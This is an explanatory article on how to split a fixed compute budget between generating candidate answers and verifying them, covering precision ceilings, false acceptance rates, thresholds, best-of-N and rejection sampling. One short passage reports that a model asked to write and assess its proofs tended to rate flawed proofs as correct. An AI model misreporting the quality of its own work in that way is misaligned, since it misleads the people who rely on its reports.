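# How to divide a fixed compute budget between generating candidates and verifying them

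## The decision and the quantities that settle it

Repeated sampling is a way to get better work from a language model, or any other fallible generator, by running it many times on the same task, judging the outputs and keeping the best. Each output, such as a proof, a program or a plain answer, is called a candidate. Whatever judges it is called a verifier, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), a second language model or a person. Generating and judging both take money or time, so anyone with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between them. Statisticians faced the same problem long ago in factory inspection and medical screening.

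Working systems divide the budget very differently. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The language model takes 86% of the running time and checking takes 9%. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the opposite split. Its model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and on the hardest problems the search starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, so it runs 4,096 checks before revising any proof. Both choices are reasonable, because Lean's checker is quick and accepts no false proofs, while a language model reading prose can miss a flaw on one reading and find it on the next.

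### From 700 problems to 13 results

A typical pipeline has four steps: generate, filter, verify, submit. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give unusually full figures for one such pipeline in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database then listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier, which reads proofs in natural language, passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27, which specialists then checked carefully. Of the 200 responses that the team could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

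*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives two reasons not to read 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Eight of the 13 problems already had a solution in the literature, and the 700 were "open" only according to the database's label.

Feng and colleagues wanted one good answer to each of many problems. More often, a system generates many candidates for a single task and has to submit one of them. In that case, rising coverage can be misleading. Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 5%, coverage is 40% for ten candidates and 92% for fifty, but the user gets a correct answer only if a person or program picks a correct candidate.

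In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured the gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy, using 256 answers by a small Llama model to each of 500 competition problems. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for 45%, a figure that had levelled off by about 64 samples. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports a wider gap on another set of mathematics problems, with coverage at 98% and majority-vote accuracy near 43%.

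Iyengar writes the probability of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists (coverage) times the chance that the system selects it if there is one. More sampling reliably raises only coverage. In Bay and Yearick's data the selection term was about one half (45 divided by 88), so an engineer who tracked only coverage would have missed the weaker term.

### Base rate, error rates and cost

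Four numbers describe the situation well enough to start calculating.

The base rate p is the share of generated candidates that are correct. A check is one call to a verifier on one candidate. The true acceptance rate t is the probability that a check accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Both rates are needed because a verifier can be much better at accepting correct candidates than at rejecting wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure hides this. When Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight language-model judges on mathematics answers, a judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

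The last number is the cost ratio, the resources used by one check divided by the resources used to generate one candidate. In Iyengar's experiments, a judge's verdict counts as one generation, a simulated check as a quarter of one, and running a test suite as zero. A human expert's check can cost many times more than generating the candidate. The ratio also depends on whether the limited resource is money, computing time or a person's time.

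Take a running example with p = 5%, t = 90% and f = 10%, in which a candidate costs 1 unit and a check 0.25. Generate 1,000 candidates and check each once:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 accepted candidates, 45 (32%) are correct. This share is the verifier's precision. The verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and rejects 90% of wrong ones, but about two-thirds of the candidates it accepts are wrong because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones 19 to 1.

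The general formula follows the same steps. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pt. It is both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Those are the only two ways to be accepted, so Bayes' rule gives

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The rule is easier to use by hand in odds form. The odds that a candidate is correct start at p to (1 − p), and one acceptance multiplies them by t/f. Here, odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, which is again a probability of 32%.

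A verifier that accepted every correct candidate (t = 100%) would raise precision only from 32% to 34%. From the same starting point, halving the false acceptance rate to 5% would raise it to 49%, and doubling the base rate to 10% would raise it to 50%. Improving the generator can therefore raise precision too, and a budget-holder choosing between generator and verifier should compare how much each improvement would raise it. With a base rate of 5%, a candidate accepted by one of the judges that accept 93% of correct candidates and 51% of incorrect ones would have only a 9% chance of being correct.

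Generating and checking the 1,000 candidates takes 1,250 units of compute, or about 9 units per accepted candidate and 28 per correct accepted candidate.

In the Erdős project, 63 of 200 responses were technically correct, a precision of 31.5%, which is almost exactly that of the running example. Measuring precision requires labels only on the responses the verifier accepts, but estimating the base rate p and the true acceptance rate t requires labels on some of the rejects too. The team had no time to grade the 488 responses that Aletheia's verifier rejected, so any correct proofs among them are uncounted, and p and t can't be worked out. Precision also depends on what "correct" means, and falls to 6.5% if a response must answer the intended question.

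### Four aims, four splits

How many candidates are enough depends on what they are for, so anyone splitting a budget has to settle the purpose first. Bay and Yearick put the number at roughly two samples per problem for estimating a model's average score on a benchmark and a few dozen for choosing an answer by vote, with no natural limit when a reliable verifier can pick out the correct answer.

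One aim is to find a single correct candidate at the lowest cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI systems one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt, and used Lean to verify the results. The best model, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra, resolved two, or 3%, from which they estimate a cost of about $10,000 per resolution. They divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, which is the right calculation when the verifier doesn't err. But the result is an average over problems that vary widely in difficulty. With further attempts, often on larger budgets, the model resolved five of the 68, one of them in all six tries, while 172 attempts at 56 others resolved none. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each conjecture resolved, though some of that was spent solving the same conjectures again. A budget-holder with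 this aim therefore mostly needs to know when to give up on a problem.

When the goal is instead to maximise the chance of success under a fixed budget, unspent compute has no value and a wrong answer counts the same as no answer, so checking can do harm. In Iyengar's data, a software agent that repairs reported faults in real programs fixed 32.5% of them with one attempt and no filter. When a language-model verifier could discard the attempt, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded correct repairs and there was no other attempt to submit. In the running example, a single candidate succeeds 5% of the time unchecked and 4.5% of the time if a rejection means submitting nothing. With two candidates, checking raises the success rate to 8.4%, because the verifier accepts at least one candidate 26% of the time and the accepted candidate is correct 32% of the time.

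Someone building a library of proved theorems, or a training set, wants to certify as many good candidates as possible, subject to some minimum precision. A precision of 32% would be too low for almost any such use, so part of the budget has to go on checking the 140 accepted candidates again. Wrongly rejecting a good candidate also matters more here, because it reduces the output, while in a search for one success it only requires another draw. Ganguly and colleagues' service belongs in this group. It proved 1,896 of 2,012 benchmark entries for about $307 at list prices, and 27% of that was spent on the 116 entries it never proved.

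The remaining aim is to catch rare bad outputs. Here the base rate is the share of outputs that are harmful, and an acceptance is an alarm. Ordinary use supplies the outputs, so the whole budget goes on checks. The more serious error is now missing a harmful output. False alarms take up reviewers' time, and they make up a larger share of alarms as harmful outputs get rarer. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the running example's verifier would be right in fewer than one alarm in a hundred.

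### The perfect verifier and the useless one

If f = 0, the formula gives a precision of 100% for any base rate above zero, and the chance of success with N candidates is 1 − (1 − pt)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows. In the running example, 50 candidates would succeed 90% of the time, against a coverage of 92%, so it hardly matters that the verifier rejects 10% of correct candidates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about proof checkers, noting that a wrongly rejected proof is a small problem because the system can generate another.

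With such a verifier, generating more candidates keeps helping. The Lean service proved 83.4% of its entries on the first attempt and 94.2% after restarts, although a restart builds on saved work and so is not an independent attempt. How quickly more generation helps still depends on the base rate, as the 172 failed attempts at Erdős problems show.

Even a "perfect" proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement, can have a false acceptance rate well above zero on the intended question, because the formal statement may not express that question correctly. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate the validity of a derivation, which a machine can confirm, from whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which they argue always depends on human judgement. They measured a set of machine-checked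 proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, but the statements relied on 218 custom definitions that a specialist would have to compare with the standard ones. The responses in the Erdős project were written in ordinary prose, but 50 of the 63 technically correct ones failed in a similar way, by answering a misprinted or misread problem.

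At the opposite extreme, t equals f. Precision then equals p, so an accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct than one drawn at random. Every check is wasted, and so is every candidate after the first if only one can go forward and nothing else distinguishes them. A verifier that accepts everything is useless in this way, because t = f = 100%. Shao and colleagues saw something similar when they prompted a model to write a proof and assess it in one go. The model tended to rate its proof as correct even where a separate verifier easily found the flaws, and they had to train it specifically to grade itself honestly.

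### The order of work

Most verifiers fall somewhere in between, and for them it helps to find the precision ceiling first. This is the success rate that more candidates cannot exceed under a given acceptance rule, so compute spent on further candidates after reaching it is wasted. In the running example, with one check per candidate, the ceiling is the 32% already calculated. The next step is to choose how many candidates to draw and how often to check each.

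That choice should account for judges making the same mistakes. A third of the wrong mathematics answers in Iyengar's data got past at least six of the eight judges, so adding a second judge can catch far fewer errors than it would if judges erred independently.

All of this depends on rates that someone has to measure, usually in a pilot, which is a small labelled trial run first. Every rule of thumb that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best available split in some setting, while plans built from a pilot stayed within 0.8 points. But these plans are made for the average task, so there is reason to depart from them as verdicts come in on a particular task, by dropping a weak candidate early or stopping altogether.

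## How false acceptances limit what more candidates can buy

The precision ceiling follows from a short calculation. Generate N candidates for one task, check each once, and submit one at random from those the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, submit nothing. In the precision formula, write a for the numerator pt and s for the denominator pt + (1 − p)f, which is the chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate. The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, the verifier's precision, however many others the verifier has also accepted. The probability of submitting a correct answer is therefore

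S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to several generators. The formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, an assumption that near-duplicate answers would violate. Submitting the first accepted candidate gives the same probability of success as submitting a random accepted one.

Only the second factor depends on N, and it rises toward 1 as N grows, so S approaches a/s. More candidates make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make the accepted candidate any more likely to be correct.

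In the running example, a = 4.5% and s = 14%, so the ceiling is 32%. The table compares the example's verifier with two better ones, one with half the false acceptance rate and one that accepts every correct candidate.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, running example | Success, f halved to 5% | Success, t raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
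| 10 | 40% | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| 30 | 79% | 32% | 46% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 49% | 34% |

Generating 30 candidates and checking each once uses 37.5 units of compute and brings success within half a point of the ceiling. The next 70 candidates use another 87.5 units and add less than half a point, even though they raise coverage by 21 points.

With up to five candidates, raising t is at least as good as halving f, because the usual failure is that the verifier accepts no correct candidate. With six or more, halving f is better, because the usual failure is then that the verifier accepts a wrong one. To raise the ceiling to 90% at this base rate, f would have to fall to about 0.5%.

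The formula describes a single task, and pooling accepted candidates across tasks can hide how much the tasks differ. Suppose the generator gets 10% of candidates right on half the tasks and none right on the other half. The average base rate is still 5%, and the precision over all accepted candidates is still 32%. But the ceiling is 50% on the first half and zero on the second, which averages to 25%. With enough candidates, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to every task in the second half.

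### When a wrong answer costs something

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. Often it is worse, for instance when a faulty program goes into use. Suppose a correct submission earns 1, submitting nothing earns 0 and a wrong submission costs L. Submitting an answer that is correct with probability q then earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only if

q > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer requires a precision above 50%, a penalty of 4 requires 80%, and a penalty of 10 requires 91%. The running example's precision of 32% is enough only if the penalty is below 0.47. Halving f raises the precision to 49%, still just short of the 50% required at a penalty of 1.

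Each extra candidate makes it more likely that the verifier will accept one to submit. This helps a little if precision is high enough and does harm if precision is too low. So when the rates are known and compute is not a constraint, the best number of candidates for a task is either zero or as many as possible.

Stroebl and colleagues found, by contrast, that the best number in practice was often small but not zero. Their November 2024 paper set out the ceiling for language models, and later work, including Iyengar's, builds on it. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with an extended version that has many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct if it also passed the extended ones. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They left out tasks where the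 original tests rejected a correct program, so t was in effect 100% and only false acceptances mattered.

They then gave each model up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task, submitted the first program that passed, and applied a penalty if it was wrong. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, and a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model in which tasks are either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs, so a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. The probability that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two.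 As a result, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, on the second 58%, and on the third 42%. With a penalty of 1, a passing program must be at least 50% likely to be correct, so the system should stop after two attempts. With a penalty of 2 it should make only one attempt, and with a penalty of 10 it should make none. The same kind of model also gives zero attempts at a penalty of 10 for almost every other generator they studied.

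The best number of attempts was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially at low penalties, because their precision fell much more slowly with further attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this slower decline.

### Why a weak generator may never catch up

The same ceiling limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the share of a weak model's test-passing programs that are correct, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models they tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o for this reason. Those models are now old, but the same comparison can be made for newer ones.

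The falsely accepted programs often had ordinary bugs. One task required a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted every number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Tasks with poor tests account for most of the difference between models, so writing better tests for those tasks could raise the ceiling more than a larger sampling budget would. It's an open question how the results would change if a language model wrote the tests, as would often happen in practice.

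Larger software tasks have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. Some tests were too thin to catch an incomplete fix. Reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks when investigator agents did most of the reviewing, and in 9.4% when human engineers did. Other tests were so strict that they rejected working solutions. On those tasks, sampling more candidates is mostly a search for a program that happens to match details missing from the instructions.

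How often a test suite accepts wrong candidates also depends on what the user needs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes to their code. All the changes in the main comparison had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged). So if "correct" means "ready to merge", the tests' precision was about one half, the level at which submitting stops being worthwhile if the penalty is 1. Some rejections were for style rather than faulty behaviour. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, and they dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer agents may do better.

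### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A better generator raises the base rate, but it can also raise the false acceptance rate, f. On the HumanEval programs, Iyengar found that f increased with ability across 17 models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues' report that weaker models produce more false positives.

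The two papers use the same term for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is one minus precision. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, which is f. Iyengar describes the result as a replication of theirs, but it is a separate finding, and both can be true.

Suppose a weak model writes 100 programs, of which 10 are correct, and the tests accept 5% of the wrong ones. Then 10 correct and 4.5 wrong programs pass, for a precision of 69%. A strong model writes 90 correct programs out of 100, and the tests accept 30% of its wrong ones. Then 90 correct and 3 wrong programs pass, for a precision of 97%. The strong model's precision is higher, even though its wrong programs are six times as likely to pass, because it writes far fewer of them.

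With t fixed, precision improves only if the odds of a correct candidate, p/(1 − p), grow by a larger factor than f. Going from 10% to 90% correct multiplies the odds by 81, which would more than offset the twentyfold rise in f between Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o. Smaller upgrades may not offset the rise in f. If doubling the running example's base rate also doubled f, the ceiling would be 33% instead of 50%, and the better generator would gain almost nothing in the long run.

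Part of Iyengar's pattern could arise because strong models fail on different tasks from weak ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Variation in Verification* by keeping only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. One of their language-model verifiers, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The share of correct answers accepted changed much less. In the cases they examined, the weak model's wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, while the strong model's followed consistently from an early mistake.

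Their results also suggest that a weak generator can sometimes come close to a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to verify both models' answers shrank the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The verifier helped the smaller model more because its errors were easier to spot. This is consistent with the ceiling, since the two models were fairly close to begin with and the smaller one still finished behind.

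For verifiers that give a score, resetting the pass mark can remove the problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When Iyengar reset the mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, about as many as expected by chance. A test suite has no pass mark to reset. With either kind of verifier, anyone who changes the generator needs to measure the verifier's error rates again.

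### Choosing how strict to be

A reward model, or a language model that marks answers out of ten, returns a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a candidate is accepted. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every threshold. The verifier accepts everything at the curve's top right corner and almost nothing near the bottom left.

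In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for a given question the base rate and this curve fully determine how accuracy grows with compute. They begin with rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time until one scores above the threshold. It needs 1/s draws on average and returns a correct answer with probability a/s.

Suppose the running example's verifier gives scores, and its usual threshold is the loosest of three. The other rates below are invented for illustration, and the last three columns are calculated with the success formula.

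| Threshold | t | f | Average draws until one passes | Ceiling | Success with 10 candidates | With 30 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 10% | 7 | 32% | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| Medium | 60% | 2% | 20 | 61% | 24% | 48% | 61% |
| Strict | 30% | 0.5% | 51 | 76% | 14% | 34% | 66% |

The strict threshold has the highest ceiling even though it rejects 70% of correct candidates, because it rejects nearly all the wrong ones. But it needs many candidates before it passes anything, so the best threshold depends on how many the budget allows: the loose one for ten candidates, the medium one for thirty and the strict one for a hundred.

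The ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, which is 9, 30 and 60 in the three rows. As the threshold rises further, t and f both shrink towards zero and their ratio approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. If that slope is m, then the limit on accuracy is

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

If the curve in the example runs straight from the strict threshold down to the origin, m is 60 and the limit stays at 76%, however strict the verifier becomes. If some scores are so high that only correct candidates reach them, the curve starts above zero on the vertical axis. The limit is then 100%, because a strict enough threshold excludes every wrong candidate with a finite amount of compute.

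The difference t − f, a common summary known as Youden's index, is a poor basis for choosing a verifier. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same procedure, which it calls accept-if-correct. Its result implies that, when nothing limits how selective the sampler may be, checking raises accuracy above the base rate by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. The division by s matters a great deal when correct candidates are rare. At a base rate of 5%, verifiers with t and f of 80% and 0%, 90% and 10%, and 100% and 20% all have an index of 80%, but their accuracy ceilings are 100%, 32% and 21%.

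### Submitting the highest score

Many systems set no threshold and submit the candidate with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Let H(y) be the share of all candidates that score below y, and suppose there are no ties. Any of the N candidates could win. A particular one is correct with probability p, and if its score is Y, it wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability H(Y)^(N−1). The probability of success is therefore

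Np × the average of H(Y)^(N−1) over the scores Y of correct candidates.

With two candidates, the probability of selecting a correct one is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where p is the probability that a candidate is correct and A is the probability that a correct candidate outscores a wrong one. If the verifier scores at random, A = 1/2 and the expression reduces to p, so the second candidate doesn't improve accuracy.

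As the number of candidates N grows, the winning score moves to the top of the range, and the success rate approaches the fraction of top-scoring candidates that are correct. Choosing at random among accepted candidates instead gives a success rate equal to the fraction of all candidates above the threshold that are correct. With many candidates, taking the top score is therefore better when the highest-scoring candidates are correct more often than accepted candidates as a whole, and worse when a few persuasive wrong answers get the highest scores.

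In the invented example, higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be correct. If candidates between the same two thresholds count as tied, best-of-N succeeds 31% of the time with ten candidates, compared with 25% for the best threshold at that size. The rates are 55% and 48% with thirty candidates, and 72% and 66% with a hundred.

With real verifiers, choosing the top-scoring candidate does not always beat accepting one that passes. In Iyengar's data on agents repairing software, which used the same verifier throughout, choosing the top score matched the best threshold for a single attempt and beat every threshold tested for two or more. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the top score from a system that combines many weak verifiers gave 86–93% success, against about 81% for answers accepted by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science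 questions, the same combined score reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict. The mathematics and science comparisons change both the verifier and the selection rule, so they are weaker evidence about the rule.

Best-of-N always submits a candidate, even when every candidate is wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and submitting nothing scores 0, the system also needs a minimum verifier score, set so that it submits the top candidate only when that candidate's chance of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L).

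### Stopping early at equal compute

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. A concave curve never gets steeper as f increases, so a higher score never makes a candidate less likely to be correct.

Rejection sampling can succeed more often than best-of-20 with the same average number of draws because it stops once it accepts a candidate, which leaves compute for tasks that need more. With a perfect verifier and a base rate of 5%, it always finds a correct candidate, after 20 draws on average. Best-of-20 uses 20 draws on every task. It fails on 36% of tasks because none of the 20 candidates is correct, and on the others it often keeps drawing after a correct candidate has appeared. With the invented scores, rejection sampling with the medium threshold succeeds 61% of the time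 at an average of about 20 draws, while best-of-20 succeeds 46% of the time.

Rejection sampling has this advantage only when tasks can share a budget. If each task had a hard limit of 20 draws, rejection sampling with the perfect verifier would also fail on 36% of tasks, though it would use only 13 draws on average. Rejection sampling is also harder to run in parallel. Its advantage disappears at very large budgets, where both methods approach the same limit, set by the slope of the curve at the origin.

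Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on individual questions by sampling 1,000 answers to each, and the predicted accuracies were close to the simulated ones. The same answers supplied both the ROC curves and the simulations, so this is better evidence that the formulas are correct than that they can forecast accuracy. They also ran rejection sampling and best-of-N on all of MATH-500 and on the GSM8K test set of grade-school math problems, with a small Qwen model writing the answers. On both, rejection sampling was more accurate at low compute, and best-of-N caught up as the number of samples grew.

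### Why small trials can mislead

Accuracy at small and large budgets depends on different parts of the verifier's ROC curve, and a verifier can do well on one part but poorly on the other. With only a few draws, rejection sampling has to accept most candidates, so its early gains in accuracy depend on the top right of the curve, where the verifier rejects only the worst answers. At large budgets, accuracy depends on the bottom left, where the verifier separates the best answers from the most convincing wrong ones.

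In the GSM8K experiment, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low compute and differed only at higher compute, so a short trial would have favoured the smaller one. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, early results for either method are compatible with any eventual accuracy from zero to 100%. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't fall as the budget grows, but it might still stop improving immediately or rise to 100%.

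Rare wrong answers with high scores cause much of the difficulty. Suppose one draw in 700 is a wrong answer that outscores everything else, so best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. A trial with ten draws would probably miss it, since its chance of appearing is only 1.4%. That chance rises to 9% with 64 draws and 76% with 1,000.

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how much data it takes to rule out such cases. To guarantee a benchmark's best-of-N accuracy to within ε for every N up to K, a tester has to generate at least on the order of K/ε answers, however regular the data look. For K = 64 and a margin of about three percentage points, that is roughly 2,000 answers, and sampling noise adds many more. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, their method needed 79,133 answers for a 95% guarantee, whereas 6,400 give an unbiased estimate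 of accuracy at every N up to 64, without the guarantee. Someone who only needs to rank a few plans can manage with fewer answers, as in Iyengar's pilots, but a pilot with a few draws per task is weak evidence about best-of-1,000 accuracy.

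## Choosing how many candidates to draw and how often to check each

The simplest way to split a budget is to fix the whole plan in advance: draw N candidates and check each one k times. If a candidate costs 1 unit and a check costs c, the plan costs

N(1 + ck),

and checking takes a share ck/(1 + ck) of that. In the running example c is 0.25, so one check per candidate takes 20% of the budget and four take half.

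A plan with several checks also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the system accepts a candidate only if all k checks accept it, and the checks err independently. A correct candidate then passes with probability t^k and a wrong one with probability f^k, and these replace t and f in the formula for the success rate S. Each extra acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 9. The odds are 81 to 19 after two checks, 729 to 19 after three and 6,561 to 19 after four, so the precision ceiling rises from 32% with one check to 81%, 97% and 99.7%. But fewer correct candidates pass (90% with one check, 66% with four), and the same budget covers fewer candidates.

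The table gives the probability of submitting a correct answer, with the number of candidates the budget covers in brackets.

| Budget | 1 check each | 2 checks | 3 checks | 4 checks | Best number of checks | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% (8) | 21% (6) | 17% (5) | 15% (5) | 1 | 20% |
| 50 | 32% (40) | 66% (33) | 64% (28) | 57% (25) | 2 | 33% |
| 150 | 32% (120) | 81% (100) | 94% (85) | 92% (75) | 3 | 43% |
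| 400 | 32% (320) | 81% (266) | 97% (228) | 99.6% (200) | 4 | 50% |

More checks per candidate are better at larger budgets because forty candidates with one check each already reach the 32% ceiling, and only a second check can raise that ceiling. A fifth check isn't worthwhile even at 400 units, where it would give 99.5%.

In the middle two rows, checking too little loses far more points than checking too much. At 50 units, one check too few loses 34 points and one too many loses 2. At 150 units, the losses are 13 and 2. If the checks are independent, someone unsure of the error rates should lean towards the extra check.

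At 10 units, the two plans perform almost equally well. One check does slightly better, partly because eight candidates at 1.25 units each use the whole budget, while six at 1.5 units each leave one unit unused. From 10.5 units upward, two checks do better. With one check, the system submits a wrong answer 48% of the time. With two, it does so only 5% of the time, because when it fails it usually submits nothing. If the penalty for a wrong answer is even 3% of the credit for a correct one, two checks are also better at 10 units.

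Requiring a candidate to pass every check works well when few candidates are correct. Accepting any candidate that passes two checks out of three keeps 97% of the correct ones and lets through 2.8% of the wrong ones. This gives a ceiling of 65%, compared with 81% for two unanimous checks, which also use less compute.

The figures for three and four checks are the least realistic because they depend most on the checks being independent, and real judges often make the same mistakes. Fixed plans also waste checks because they keep checking the 86% of candidates that the first check rejects. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) reports that a plan that adjusted as results came in matched the success of the fixed plan that used the least compute, while using on average 2.9 times less compute on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming. These results count only tasks where at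 least one sampled candidate was correct.

### Two effects of the base rate

When correct candidates are rare, each acceptance is less trustworthy, so a plan needs more checks to reach a given precision. Solving the odds rule for k shows how many. To reach a precision of q takes at least

k = [ln(q/(1 − q)) + ln((1 − p)/p)] / ln(t/f)

checks. For a precision of 95% in the running example this comes to 2.7, so three in practice. At a base rate of 50% it comes to 1.3, so two. The number grows slowly, since the odds of a correct candidate have to fall ninefold before the plan needs one more check.

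The number of draws grows much faster as the base rate falls. For a small base rate, a plan needs about 3/(pt^k) candidates to have a 95% chance that at least one correct candidate survives all its checks. That is 82 candidates at a base rate of 5% with three checks each, and ten times as many at 0.5%, even if each candidate still gets only three checks.

Both effects show up in the plan that succeeds 90% of the time with the least compute. At a base rate of 50%, the plan draws five candidates and checks each twice, using 7.5 units of compute. At 5%, it draws 68 candidates and checks each three times, using 119 units. Checking takes a larger share of the compute at the lower base rate.

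With a fixed budget, however, the two effects conflict, and the need for more draws can outweigh the need for more checks. At 10 units, one check per candidate is better when the base rate is 5%, as the table shows, but two are better when it is 50%, succeeding 95% of the time against 90% for one. At 5%, eight candidates include a correct one only 34% of the time, so drawing two fewer to make room for second checks loses more than it gains. At 50%, eight candidates almost always include a correct one, so the main risk is accepting a wrong one, and a second check removes most of that risk. Checking more when correct candidates are rare is therefore good advice if the budget can be raised to match, but it may lower the success rate if the budget is fixed.

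The ratio of the compute for one check to the compute for one candidate matters about as much. If each check used 2 units instead of 0.25, the best plan at 50 units would be to draw ten candidates and check each twice, and it would succeed 33% of the time instead of 66%. Drawing 85 candidates and checking each three times would take 595 units instead of 149. A ratio of 2 is ordinary when the verifier is a language model that writes a critique before giving its verdict.

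### Checking against voting

Another option is to skip checking, spend the whole budget on candidates, and submit the most common answer. This works only when answers can be compared, as numbers or multiple-choice letters can, and it depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If every wrong answer in the running example were different, a vote over 50 candidates would be right 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the best plan with checks using the same compute. If instead one wrong answer came up 10% of the time, twice as often as the right one, that answer would usually win the vote.

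Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods at equal compute. Their verifier was a language model that worked through a solution step by step and ended with a yes or no. They took the probability it gave to "yes" as a score, averaged the scores over V separate critiques of each of S solutions, and submitted the solution with the highest average. The same underlying model wrote solutions and critiques, so compute is proportional to the amount of text, and they measured it as

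C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. This is the cost formula for the fixed plan with different letters.

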